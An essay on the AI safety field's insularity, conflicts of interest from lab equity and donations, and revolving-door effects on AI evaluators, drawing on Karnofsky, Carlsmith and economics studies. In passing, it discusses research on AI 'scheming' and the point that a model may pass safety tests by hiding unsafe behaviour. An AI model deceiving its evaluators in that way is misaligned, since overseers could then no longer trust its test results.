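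A commenter on the first essay in the *What just happened?* series offered a simpler explanation for the whole history, that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment and that anyone who drew attention to powerful AI would also inspire some people to race towards it. On this view, alignment researchers may have had no better option, and where they worked mattered less. MIRI stayed outside the labs and hasn't solved alignment either, which fits this explanation, though it had far less money. Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these debates, added that MIRI had once planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team, which suggests that people outside the labs can also choose bad strategies.

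Ngo is also describing people he knows. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he reports that Resolution, where Irving is now chief scientist, offered him a job after informal talks with Irving and two others, but later withdrew the offer out of concern that his published political opinions would make it harder to hire other people. This is a reason to check his account of Irving against another source. Mallaby's book on DeepMind also describes Irving as important there.

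Ngo believes the community is repeating its errors. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?* quotes his list, which includes trusting Anthropic too much, as people once trusted OpenAI, and building automated alignment researchers. Automated alignment researchers are a good test of his argument, because an AI system that can do alignment research can presumably do other AI research too. If labs describe such systems as safety projects, they are still using the framing he criticises.

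### A field that talks mostly to itself

One person can spread a framing more easily in a small field whose members rarely hear from outsiders. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller measured one barrier to outside contact, the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. Ethics researchers mostly study harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, while safety researchers put more weight on loss of control and other catastrophes.

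Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They grouped the authors by the keywords in their papers and linked those who had written a paper together. They found that 83.1% of the links joined two people from the same group, a measure called homophily.

Their figures imply that for every 100 links between a safety author and an ethics author, there were about 277 between two safety authors and 214 between two ethics authors. About 83% of links were therefore within a group, compared with about half if authors had chosen partners at random.

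This calculation does not treat people who publish on both subjects as a separate group, although they make up 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, so the headline figure probably overstates the divide. Contact between the fields depends on a few people and papers. Only 5% of the papers account for more than 85% of the connections, and when Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, homophily rose to 90.7%.

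The study supports the idea that a few people can link two communities, but it doesn't record where anyone worked or whether they changed jobs. It also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much of the AI safety community publishes.

Transformer reports that safety researchers have their own training programmes, funders and forums, which keep them apart from the rest of academia, and that many share offices, homes and friends with people at the labs. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, once asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at mainstream conferences. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, didn't know how to write such papers, or were too busy. A better reason is that conferences are slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest take about three months, which is a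 very long time in frontier AI.

Researchers in such a field can mistake a popular topic for a productive one. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by taking apart its internal workings. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called the surge of interest in it misguided, and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. Some language researchers complained that newcomers were reinventing existing methods. If Hendrycks is right, a lab and its allies changed what people worked on through money and prestige, without anyone having to move between organisations. But a field can also grow because its early results are interesting, and Ngo, who is not an admirer of Anthropic, praises the company's early work on interpretability.

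Insularity can also affect how researchers interpret results. Critics compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with research on ape language 50 years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language were too quick to see it. They noted that most of the scheming papers came from a small, overlapping set of authors, most of whom already expected very powerful AI soon. The critics took the risk seriously but wanted more careful evidence. The attack on Hugging Face has since shown that the worry about AI agents wasn't just groupthink.

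Outside checks would help separate sound results from shared assumptions, but they seem to be rare. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers as a pilot for a larger study. Nine discussed their limitations in some depth, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With only ten papers and one person coding them, the true share with such a check could be as high as 28%. Even so, most readers have to judge this research largely by who wrote it, which gives a well-known researcher's choice of employer more influence.

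## Money, family ties and other conflicts of interest

Readers who judge research largely by its author also need to know what the author stands to gain. Some people in the AI safety community own shares in a lab whose safety they assess. Others are related to people who run a lab, or work for nonprofits that may soon depend on donations from lab staff. People usually call all of these conflicts of interest, and those said to have one often take it as an accusation of dishonesty.

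### What counts as a conflict

The ethicist Dennis Thompson gave the standard definition of a conflict of interest in *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), a New England Journal of Medicine article. He defined it as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as money, tends to have too much influence on a person's professional judgment about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. Spevick (2003) quotes this definition in *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*.

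"Tends to" describes what usually happens to people in that position, so someone can have a conflict and still judge well. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a guide for American medicine, refers instead to a risk of undue influence. Under this guide, the conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest influences anyone. The guide bases its assessment on the person's situation because outsiders can rarely discover motives and may not be able to tell whether a decision was sound until it has done harm.

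Rodwin, in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, finds that a conflict of interest in American law requires both a duty to serve someone or perform a role and an incentive or competing loyalty that encourages the person to breach that duty. An engineer hired to make Claude better at coding, and paid partly in Anthropic shares, has no obvious conflict in this sense, because the shares reward the engineer for doing the job. A researcher who is also paid in shares and tells the public whether Claude is safe does have a conflict, because people rely on that judgment and the shares reward a favourable answer.

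A conflict of interest can be apparent without being actual. Suppose a journalist discovers that a researcher at an evaluator used to work at Anthropic, and assumes she still has shares. If she has sold them all, she can clear up the matter by saying so. If she still has them, explaining won't resolve the conflict, and according to Davis, in *Commentary on "Boundary Between Professional Engineering Society and State Licensing Board"*, she would have to give up the shares, withdraw from the work, or get the informed consent of the people she is judging for.

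Many organisations use the terms differently. *Policies on doctors' declaration of interests in medical organisations* found that 29 of 31 policies referred to actual, potential and perceived conflicts. In their guide, the National Academies object to contrasting actual with perceived conflicts, because the contrast suggests that a person has no actual conflict until they have done something wrong. Davis's usage avoids this problem, since the researcher with shares has an actual conflict even if her report is faultless.

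Conflicts also vary in severity. The National Academies' guide's criteria include how likely undue influence is, which depends on how much the secondary interest is worth, how long and close the relationship is, and how much freedom the person has in making decisions. They also include how much harm a bad decision could do and whether anyone independent would check it. A chief executive who owns shares has a far more serious conflict than a junior engineer who does.

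### Shares held by safety staff

When Carlsmith announced he was joining Anthropic to work on Claude's character, one commenter asked why he was comfortable taking equity. The commenter thought someone in such a job should make sure they wouldn't lose huge sums if their own assessment suggested that training or releasing a model was unsafe.

Safety employees who own shares in their company can lose large sums if it follows their advice. For example, if an employee has $4 million in shares and delaying a model would cut the share price by 5%, the delay would cost the employee $200,000. Advice that the company can easily ignore is less likely to affect the share price, but also less likely to prevent harm.

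Another Anthropic employee with equity replied that owning it hardly affected their decisions. They said they had argued inside the company for things that would cost it money, and couldn't remember thinking about their shares while doing so. They thought the share price accounted for only a tiny fraction of their total bias, which also came from their social circle, their secure and prestigious job, the pleasure of being an insider, and their reluctance to hurt people's feelings.

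A reader answered that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not thinking about the money is poor evidence that it has no effect. The National Academies' guide supports this point, citing evidence from research on doctors that even small gifts may influence decisions, and that the person may not notice. The employee agreed that outsiders had reason to doubt their account, but remained confident in it.

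The employee may still be right that friends and colleagues have more influence than shares, but nobody has measured either effect at an AI lab. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, argue that medical researchers should distinguish interests from conflicts of interest. A conflict, in their view, is something a person could in principle remove, and it pushes judgment in a predictable direction. Shares meet both criteria, and a close relationship can too, since people tend to favour their friends, but a belief about AI or training in philosophy does not. They also point out that the evidence of bias is strongest for money, because industry funding biases studies of drugs, tobacco and food towards the sponsor's product. *Understanding “interests”* reports growing evidence that non-financial interests can also cause problems, though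 researchers have studied them less.

Bero and Grundy's distinction between financial interests and beliefs matters for the common retort that safety nonprofits are just as biased as labs. In a Scottish case in 2005, a judge considered a tobacco company's paid experts less biased than the unpaid experts on the other side, who had devoted their careers to the subject. By similar reasoning, a researcher who has worried about AI for 20 years would have as much of a conflict as one who owns Anthropic shares. Bero and Grundy would call the worry a belief, which other people can argue with. But a nonprofit researcher whose salary comes from donors who fear AI has a financial interest too, although it is probably worth much less than a lab employee's equity.

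One commenter accepted that colleagues distort people's judgment more than shares do but, unlike the employee, concluded that safety staff should refuse the equity and also have a plan for resisting their colleagues' opinions. The commenter thought this applied to AI pessimists too, but that people working on a product that might destroy the world should meet a higher standard.

The participants also disagreed about how owning shares affects a person's credibility. Someone who calls for caution at their own expense might be more persuasive. But many outsiders believe that companies talk about extinction because it is good for business, so they can't tell that a warning costs the speaker money. Colleagues know that it does, and an employee with shares can tell them that everyone at the company would lose money.

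Carlsmith decided to accept the equity for the time being, despite the conflict of interest. He agreed that staff who choose safety over profit could lose money, and a great deal of it if Anthropic dropped out of the AI race. He thought this was a problem for every employee, because Anthropic describes its mission as roughly doing what is best for the world. On that view, even an engineer who improves Claude's coding has a duty that owning shares could interfere with.

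He weighed this against the good he could do by donating the money, his own security, his freedom to change jobs or fund his own projects, and help for his family. He said openly that some of these reasons were selfish. He planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares fall, and to reconsider if his influence grew.

He was less sure what the general rule should be. Labs could pay everyone in cash, or pay only safety staff in cash of equal value. If they did neither, safety staff could avoid the conflict by taking lower pay, but that would make safety jobs less attractive than jobs making models more powerful. For safety staff, equal pay in cash looks best, since it removes most of the incentive without penalising those who accept it. They would still have an interest in keeping a well-paid job, though, and they couldn't introduce the policy themselves.

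### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit, so Open Philanthropy received no equity. *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) says the money mattered less than the accompanying partnership. Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board, visit roughly once a week, and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director.

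Board seats usually come with investments. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, describe how venture capital firms insist on seats to protect their money. Open Philanthropy wanted a seat on OpenAI's board to influence how the company approached safety. It expected OpenAI to be extraordinarily important if powerful AI arrived within about 20 years, and thought it could do more good by being close to such an organisation than by funding only groups that worked on risk.

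The funder disclosed at the end of its explanation that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also its technical advisors and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

On Thompson's definition this was an actual conflict of interest. Karnofsky's job was to help Open Philanthropy spend its money where it would do the most good, and he had strong personal reasons to think well of OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's reliance on its advisors made the conflict worse. It had singled out OpenAI and DeepMind as the two labs most worth being close to, "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". It doesn't say which ones it meant, but two of its technical advisors worked at OpenAI.

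Open Philanthropy also cited personal ties in its argument for the grant, saying that existing informal relationships between the two staffs would help them communicate. That may well have been true. In a field this small, a funder that refused to deal with anyone its staff knew could have made few grants. Friendship can also give a grantmaker accurate information about who is competent, but it makes it harder to notice when a friend's project is a bad idea.

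The grant was eight times the $3.75 million over three years that the funder recommended for MIRI that October, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017). The difference doesn't prove favouritism, since training AI models costs far more than MIRI's theoretical work and the funder had given other reasons for the grant's size. Outsiders could raise the question only because of the disclosure.

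People also disagree about what the money changed. Someone who had reviewed messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that, without the grant, OpenAI would probably simply have raised its next round of funding sooner. Another participant replied that research on new AI methods is partly luck, so extra money pays for more attempts and improves the chance of a result that attracts an investor like Microsoft. The first writer also said that Karnofsky, as a director, had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but conceded that it is hard to show what any one director changed.

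Open Philanthropy later had a more formal process. Its grant investigators must update a list of their interests at least once a year. Open Philanthropy says its lawyers then decide which interests are material, and the remedy can be to tell the people who approve the grant, bring in an independent reviewer, or have the investigator step aside. But according to a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, the funder stopped publishing such relationships by default in August 2017, five months after the OpenAI grant. If so, the process may protect the funder's decisions better than before but give readers less information to judge them.

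### Karnofsky's changing roles

Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president, has affected each of his later jobs differently, because each gave him a duty to different people.

| Role | Whom he was there to serve | What could pull the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Head of Open Philanthropy | The funder's donors and the causes they support | His engagement, and later marriage, into a family working at labs |
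| Carnegie Endowment, from 2024 | People who wanted impartial analysis of AI policy | His wife's shares in Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Anthropic, from January 2025 | Anthropic and the public good it says it pursues | His household's interest in the share price |

At the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky worked on policies that would affect Anthropic, where his wife was president. Carnegie disclosed the marriage on his profile, along with his financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through her. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (Karnofsky, 2024), he explained that he wanted to clarify his role in Open Philanthropy's funding decisions, especially because of his marriage. A reader, Adam Scholl, found the new arrangement more alarming than the old one. He guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if AI development paused, and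 asked whether he was doing anything about it. Karnofsky replied that his wife wasn't currently planning to sell all her equity.

Karnofsky wrote that his new role gave him no authority over grants and that people would have to decide for themselves how much weight to give his conflict of interest. He had said publicly that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him. He also believed that almost everything he advocated would reduce the value of the shares, if it had any effect.

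That defence depends on what the law is compared with. A law requiring safety tests probably costs Anthropic money compared with having no law, but it would be far more profitable for the company than a ban on building stronger models. Someone who sincerely wants a pause but spends his career on measures that let development continue is therefore promoting the policy that costs Anthropic less, of the two he supports. He says he does this because he thinks a pause is unattainable, and that may be the reason.

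Anthropic hired Holden Karnofsky in January 2025 without announcing it. Fortune (2025) reported the move the next month, after he had updated his LinkedIn profile, and said he was working on the responsible scaling policy. The introduction to 80,000 Hours' interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* says that because of his wife's stake in Anthropic, people could not see him as independent no matter where he worked. This is a reasonable argument for taking the job, since working for Anthropic at least makes his loyalties obvious, whereas some readers might overlook them if he worked at a think tank.

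He went on to lead the revision of that policy, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* That revision removed the promises to pause. The conflict is close to the most severe possible under the National Academies' criteria, because the shares are worth a great deal, the relationship is permanent, he had wide discretion, and a mistake could do enormous harm. None of this shows that he would have written the policy differently without the shares, since competition alone could explain the change.

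In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Karnofsky wrote that he hadn't meant to deny that his conflict of interest was influencing his views. He had assumed readers knew that his wife owned a lot of Anthropic equity, and he edited a post to say so and to mention her OpenAI shares. He wouldn't give the amount, and thought readers didn't need it. But an approximate figure would be useful, because the seriousness of a conflict depends partly on the size of the interest.

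Holden Karnofsky's case can't show whether shares in a lab change people's views on AI risk. He was already engaged to Daniela Amodei when he joined OpenAI's board, so he has had close family at a lab for most of his public work on AI, and little earlier work exists to compare it with.

### Trustees who also lead nonprofits

Members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company, so they do not have the conflict that troubled Carlsmith's critics. However, several trustees have also led organisations with their own reasons to take an interest in Anthropic.

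Jason Matheny was an Anthropic trustee while he ran RAND. If RAND recommended a rule that would hurt Anthropic, he would owe RAND frank advice and Anthropic his help in pursuing its mission. Under the National Academies' guide, this would probably be a conflict of obligation, because neither duty is obviously more important. Rodwin's legal definition counts competing loyalties as a conflict of interest. Under either definition, a trustee without shares can still have a reason to go easy on the company.

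Christiano, another early trustee, helped govern a company that his own nonprofit, ARC, was advising. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that he is married to Ajeya Cotra, who led AI funding at Open Philanthropy. Although links like these are legitimate individually, together they mean that a funder, an evaluator and a lab can each consult someone who seems independent and still hear from the same small group.

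Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's move from the trust to a senior job at Anthropic raises a different problem, because trustees help choose the directors who supervise the company's executives, and those executives can offer a trustee a job. The possibility of a job is a secondary interest even for a trustee who never thinks about it. A waiting period between the two roles would reduce that interest.

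### How much money Anthropic's staff may give away

All seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. In March 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer estimated that the pledges were worth a combined $37.8 billion, using a Forbes estimate that each founder owned about 1.8%. By June, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion and it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing (Gamboa, 2026, *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits*). If each founder still owned about 1.8%, the pledges were then worth about $97 billion (965 × 0.018 × 0.8 × 7).

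These were estimates of paper wealth. In February the company let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, but buyers reportedly had trouble finding people willing to sell. The shares began trading publicly on 19 November. The founders could still give slowly or change their minds, and Karnofsky has said his wife's pledge is not legally binding.

Other employees can pledge shares to charity under a matching scheme. An employee who had been helping colleagues with their plans described it in the discussion of Carlsmith's post. Anthropic adds three dollars for each dollar pledged by relatively early staff, on up to half of their equity, and one dollar for each dollar pledged by later staff, on up to a quarter.

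Suppose an early Anthropic employee has $1 million in equity and pledges half. Anthropic adds three times that amount, or $1.5 million, so charities receive $2 million and the employee keeps $500,000. A later employee with the same equity could pledge $250,000, and Anthropic would add the same amount, so charities would receive $500,000.

Pledging shares reduces the employee's personal stake in the company, but may increase the total at stake for someone who cares about the charities. If the match is also in shares and the price falls by 10%, the early employee in the example loses $50,000 and the charities lose $200,000. Without the pledge, the employee would have lost $100,000 and the charities nothing. The pledge shows that the employee isn't greedy, but the conflict of interest remains, because an altruistic employee who thinks a charity can save lives with that money has a stronger reason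 than before to want Anthropic to prosper.

### Who may receive it

Much of the money may go to causes unrelated to AI. Many Anthropic employees are involved in effective altruism, whose donors often pay for malaria nets and other cheap ways of saving lives. Transformer also predicts gifts to political campaigns and to funds that advise donors on AI safety, such as Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy.

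Donations from Anthropic employees would be most awkward for organizations that evaluate AI companies. Anthropic's revised scaling policy recommends that independent reviewers assess companies' safety claims, and requires that these reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Karnofsky noted on LessWrong that the company's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the kinds of nonprofits that might do these reviews. An evaluator that owns no Anthropic shares could still rely on donations that depend on the company's share price.

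Nonprofits differ in how they handle donations from AI companies and their staff. METR, which takes no money from AI companies, told Transformer that it also refuses money from their executives and from people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It said that it is usually stricter in practice and has turned donations down. Under the rule as written, an Anthropic engineer who never deals with METR could still donate to it. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large labs. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had published no policy on gifts from lab employees.

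It is hard to say how much evaluators already receive, and some published totals are misleading. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, puts Coefficient Giving's support for AI safety research at about $336 million since 2017. It later gives the same figure for the funder's grants to all causes since 2011, which can't be right, since it also reports that the funder expected to give away about $1 billion in 2026 alone. The article also says that the founders' pledge of $37.8 billion is roughly seven times the $336 million, when it is more than 100 times as much.

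Even if the figure for AI safety is correct, most of the money may not have gone to anyone who checks the labs. Five grants in Open Philanthropy's records total about $39.5 million, three-quarters of which went to OpenAI. The rest went to MIRI, RAND, the MATS fellowship and a Berkeley laboratory that needed computing power. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* mentions only about $1.5 million for evaluation itself, which went to METR's predecessor in 2022. There may be other grants, but a total for AI safety is not the same as the amount spent on checking the labs.

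### Anthropic's gifts to an advocacy group

Anthropic also gives money as a company. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, and in July another $20 million. Anthropic (2026) said the group could use both gifts only for public education and policy work, and not to influence the election of any candidate.

In March, however, Transformer had described Public First Action as a group that backs candidates, including Alex Bores. Both statements can be true, because a restricted gift can free up other money. Suppose a group has $10 million each for education and elections, then receives $20 million for education only. It can move its original education budget to elections and still spend twice as much on education as before. Nobody has shown that Public First Action did this, but the restriction alone doesn't rule it out.

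Anthropic supports policies that include independent testing, civil penalties and a way for governments to block dangerous models. These would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors, so its gifts to Public First Action aren't simply an attempt to avoid regulation. Still, a company that already does much of the required testing may find such rules cheaper to follow than its rivals do. Public First Action has a conflict of interest because it decides which safeguards to demand while relying on money from a company that would have to obey them. The best evidence of its independence would be a campaign for a law that Anthropic opposes.

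### Whether dependence weakens criticism

In March 2026 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that donations from Anthropic's staff could capture the nonprofits that oversee the company, even if everyone involved behaved well. Effective altruism sent people to work at AI companies, where they became rich, and they would now donate to organisations run by like-minded people, including some that judge the companies. The writer considers a nonprofit captured once its funding makes it less able to publish findings that would hurt its funders, whether or not it has any such findings.

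This can happen without threats. Suppose ten nonprofits have budgets of $2 million each, and five of them want AI development to stop. Lab employees then donate $10 million, giving $8 million of it to the other five because their work seems more useful. The five that want a halt have gained $2 million, but their share of total funding has fallen from 50% to 40%. No one has changed their mind or suppressed a report. The drug companies' selection of friendly researchers works the same way, except that the lab employees may never think about their employer's interests.

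In a 2017 footnote to its OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy warned that if it provided too much of an organisation's money, the organisation might become accountable mainly to its funder. The funder would then have to choose between giving advice that nobody else balanced and leaving the organisation with hardly any accountability.

Anthropic has thousands of employees with different opinions, which gives a critical nonprofit some protection against retaliation by any one donor. This variety gives less protection against a shared reaction, since a report that angers one employee may anger many. The employees' donations also depend on the value of the same asset, Anthropic stock. If a damning safety report halved the share price, it would roughly halve what all of them could give, including those who admired the report.

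Some grantees do criticise the labs. The Center for AI Safety got nearly half its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy between 2022 and 2023, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. In November 2026 it led the statement calling Anthropic unsafe. MIRI received money from Open Philanthropy in 2017, and its president is now among Anthropic's fiercest critics. The same article describes SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' safety practices. Its main funder, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. SaferAI has downgraded Anthropic three times, though it still ranks the company first.

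These examples show that dependence doesn't always silence people. They are weaker evidence of how money from Anthropic's own staff would affect people, because most of that money hasn't arrived, and Open Philanthropy's money came from a Facebook founder's fortune. They also leave out groups that never got a grant. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund the group in order to serve Anthropic's interests. The funder might instead think that PauseAI's campaigns don't work, and a rejected applicant can't easily tell which explanation is right.

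The forum writer made predictions that could settle some of this by about 2031. If the argument is right, money from Anthropic shares will make up more than 40% of AI safety nonprofits' funding, and groups that recommend binding limits on AI will grow more slowly than the rest. METR's budget will grow more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless governments or other donors fund it. The writer would admit being wrong if most funding came from outside the industry and nonprofits' findings led to binding limits on Anthropic. Slow growth alone would be weak evidence of capture, since a group can grow slowly because its work is poor.

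Refusing the money has drawbacks too. According to tax filings cited in *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Redwood Research had revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. The drop could reflect the timing of one large grant, but it shows how few donors such a group may have. A nonprofit that refused donations from everyone at Anthropic might rely even more on Coefficient Giving, which has asked for more funders to enter the field and correct its blind spots.

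METR's refusal of donations from lab employees is easier to justify than a general ban on such donations would be. A group that develops new safety methods can accept them at little risk, because other researchers can test whether the methods work. An evaluator mainly provides judgments, and outsiders often can't repeat its tests because they don't have access to the models. METR still needs the labs' permission to do its work, so refusing the donations removes only one of the ways it depends on the labs.

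## What other professions found, and which rules might help

METR could refuse every donation connected with a lab and still employ people who hope to work at one. Labs pay far more than nonprofits, so an evaluator who wants a lab job has a reason not to annoy a possible employer. Nobody appears to have studied whether this incentive affects what evaluators conclude about AI companies. Economists have studied the same incentive among credit-rating analysts, patent examiners and government lawyers, because they can match these people's decisions with their later careers.

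### Leniency towards a future employer

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and their analysts often leave to work for companies they have rated. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared the ratings these analysts gave their future employers with other agencies' ratings, which should also have risen if the companies' finances had really improved. The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings, which became less informative, but there was no sign that they inflated other firms' ratings. The effect was modest, roughly 10% of a standard deviation in the ratings, according to *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018).

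Their own study covers just over a million American patent applications. Patent examiners often leave the government for law firms that file applications, where they can earn much more. The examiner's and law firm's names both appear at the top of their correspondence, so each side knows who the other is. Supervisors have to approve junior examiners' decisions but rarely look at them closely.

Patent examiners granted 12.6–17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. In standard deviations, this is about twice the effect among rating analysts. Other inventors cited these patents 21–27% less often, which suggests that the examiners approved weaker applications. The patent office assigns applications almost at random within each technical speciality, so the examiners couldn't have produced this result by picking easy applications from firms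 they liked.

Tabakovic and Wollmann have three pieces of evidence that sorting doesn't fully explain why patent examiners favoured their future employers. Sorting here means that an examiner admires a firm, approves more of its applications for that reason, and later chooses to work there. Examiners who later left were also lenient towards other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, where they might have looked for work. They favoured their future employers most in years when firms were hiring. They also favoured firms near their old universities, while examiners who stayed at the patent office didn't. None of this requires a secret deal, since an examiner can avoid upsetting possible employers without discussing it with anyone.

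### Toughness before a move

Lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) often leave to join the law firms that defend companies against it. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2015) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private firms. For each case, the researchers looked at the damages the SEC collected, whether its lawyers also referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether they charged the company's chief executive.

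SEC lawyers who later joined firms specialising in SEC cases had been tougher than their colleagues. When a lawyer's future employer was at the 75th percentile of specialisation rather than the median, damages were 28% higher, criminal proceedings were 6.8% more likely, and charges against the chief executive were 7.4% more likely. But some outcomes were weaker when these lawyers worked in Washington or joined firms that already employed many former SEC staff.

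The largest favour an SEC lawyer could do a company would be not to bring a case, and the study couldn't detect that because the SEC doesn't release data on companies it investigates but doesn't charge. When Robert Khuzami, a former head of SEC enforcement, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, he cited research on SEC lawyers' careers to argue that the revolving door doesn't weaken enforcement. *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*, by POGO, a group that monitors the US government, replied that such studies may miss the revolving door's subtler effects.

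*The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) found both toughness and leniency among analysts at the rating agency Moody's. The study matched 245 analysts with 24,406 ratings they gave between 2000 and 2009 to securities made by bundling loans together. Investment banks create and sell these securities, and 27% of the analysts later joined a prestigious bank that did so. Kempf judged each analyst's accuracy by how much a separate team at Moody's later had to correct the ratings.

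The banks were 78% more likely to hire an analyst who was one standard deviation more accurate than average, which means more accurate than about five in six colleagues. The chance of a bank job also seemed to make analysts work harder. Kempf estimated this effect from changes in the banks' demand for staff and from the departures of colleagues who had started in the same year. A one standard deviation rise in an analyst's chance of getting such a job improved accuracy by 38–44%.

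Yet an analyst who was generous to a particular bank's securities was also more likely to get a job at that bank. According to the economics publication ProMarket, Kempf argues that analysts rarely rate a future employer before they move, so the gain in effort may matter more than the favours. But Kempf compared Moody's analysts only with one another, so even the most accurate of them could have been far too generous without the study showing it.

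### Why the results differ

Future employers seem to have rewarded different behaviour. A law firm that files patents benefits when examiners are lenient. A firm that defends companies against the SEC needs people who know how the SEC builds a strong case, and tough enforcement may bring it more clients. An investment bank wants both high ratings for its own securities and skilled analysts, which could explain why Kempf found both effects. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) similarly concludes that the revolving door is more desirable at some government agencies than at others.

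Like the investment bank, an AI lab wants both favourable reports on its own models and people who are good at finding faults. An evaluator who finds a way around a lab's safeguards shows skill and gives the lab something to fix. One who concludes that the lab shouldn't release its model may show just as much skill, but could cost the lab a great deal of money. The prospect of a job at a lab might therefore make evaluators more thorough when they look for faults that are cheap to fix, and more lenient when they judge whether a model is safe enough to release. Nobody has tested this prediction.

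The SEC study also bears on people who move from a lab to an evaluator. In a smaller set of 195 lawyer-case pairings, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference in how tough lawyers were if they had come to the SEC from private law firms. This is mildly reassuring about evaluators who used to work at labs. But the lawyers had mostly worked for firms that represent companies, rather than for the companies themselves, and they probably didn't own shares in those companies.

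### What carries over to AI evaluators

A patent examiner can refuse a patent, and SEC lawyers can take a company to court. METR can publish its findings but can't stop a lab from releasing a model, so a lenient evaluator does less for a lab than a lenient examiner does for an inventor. The lab still gets a favourable report from a body that the public considers independent, which may be worth a lot if it wants to reassure regulators and investors.

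Evaluators also need the labs' permission to do much of their work. At the end of 2025, most had the same access to models as ordinary users, and only a few had early or privileged access. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include the leading labs, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate". An SEC lawyer who plans to stay at the SEC for life has no reason to please the companies, but an evaluator who would never work at a lab may still fear losing access to its models, and rules about changing jobs can't remove that fear.

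Evaluators' mistakes are also harder to detect. Moody's could correct a rating after borrowers missed their payments. Calling an AI system safe means claiming that something won't happen, and Navaie argues that a system may pass its tests because it is hiding unsafe behaviour. If a model causes no disaster for a year, the evaluator who approved it may have been right or lucky. A lab that wanted to hire the most accurate evaluators, as the banks did with analysts, would have trouble identifying them.

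There are also too few reports for a study like the one on patents. Suppose half of all evaluations favour the lab, and researchers compare 20 by people who later joined that lab with 20 by people who didn't. The difference would have a standard error of √(2 × 0.25 / 20), or about 16 percentage points, so researchers could easily miss an effect as large as the one among patent examiners. To detect a ten-point difference reliably, they would need about 400 evaluations in each group.

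Unlike most patent examiners, AI evaluators usually work on an assessment with several colleagues and publish it under their organisation's name, so colleagues can challenge a lenient judgment. This helps less if most of them hope to join the same few labs. Patent examiners extended their leniency to firms that might have hired them, and almost every company an AI evaluator assesses is a possible employer.

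### Disclosure and recusal

Disclosure is the easiest rule to adopt. An evaluator could list in each report which authors used to work at the lab, which still own shares in it, and which have discussed a job there in the past year. Readers would know which judgments to check more carefully, and nobody would have to leave the project.

People may not comply with disclosure rules, however. American stock analysts must disclose in their research reports if they are seeking or have accepted a job at a company they cover. Hedge Fund Alpha's *The Revolving-Door of Sell-Side Analysts* describes a search through hundreds of reports by analysts who later made such a move. The search found no disclosures, and the industry's regulator doesn't appear to have punished any of these analysts. Outsiders can usually find out where someone used to work, but job talks are private, and an employee may not want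 their employer to know about them.

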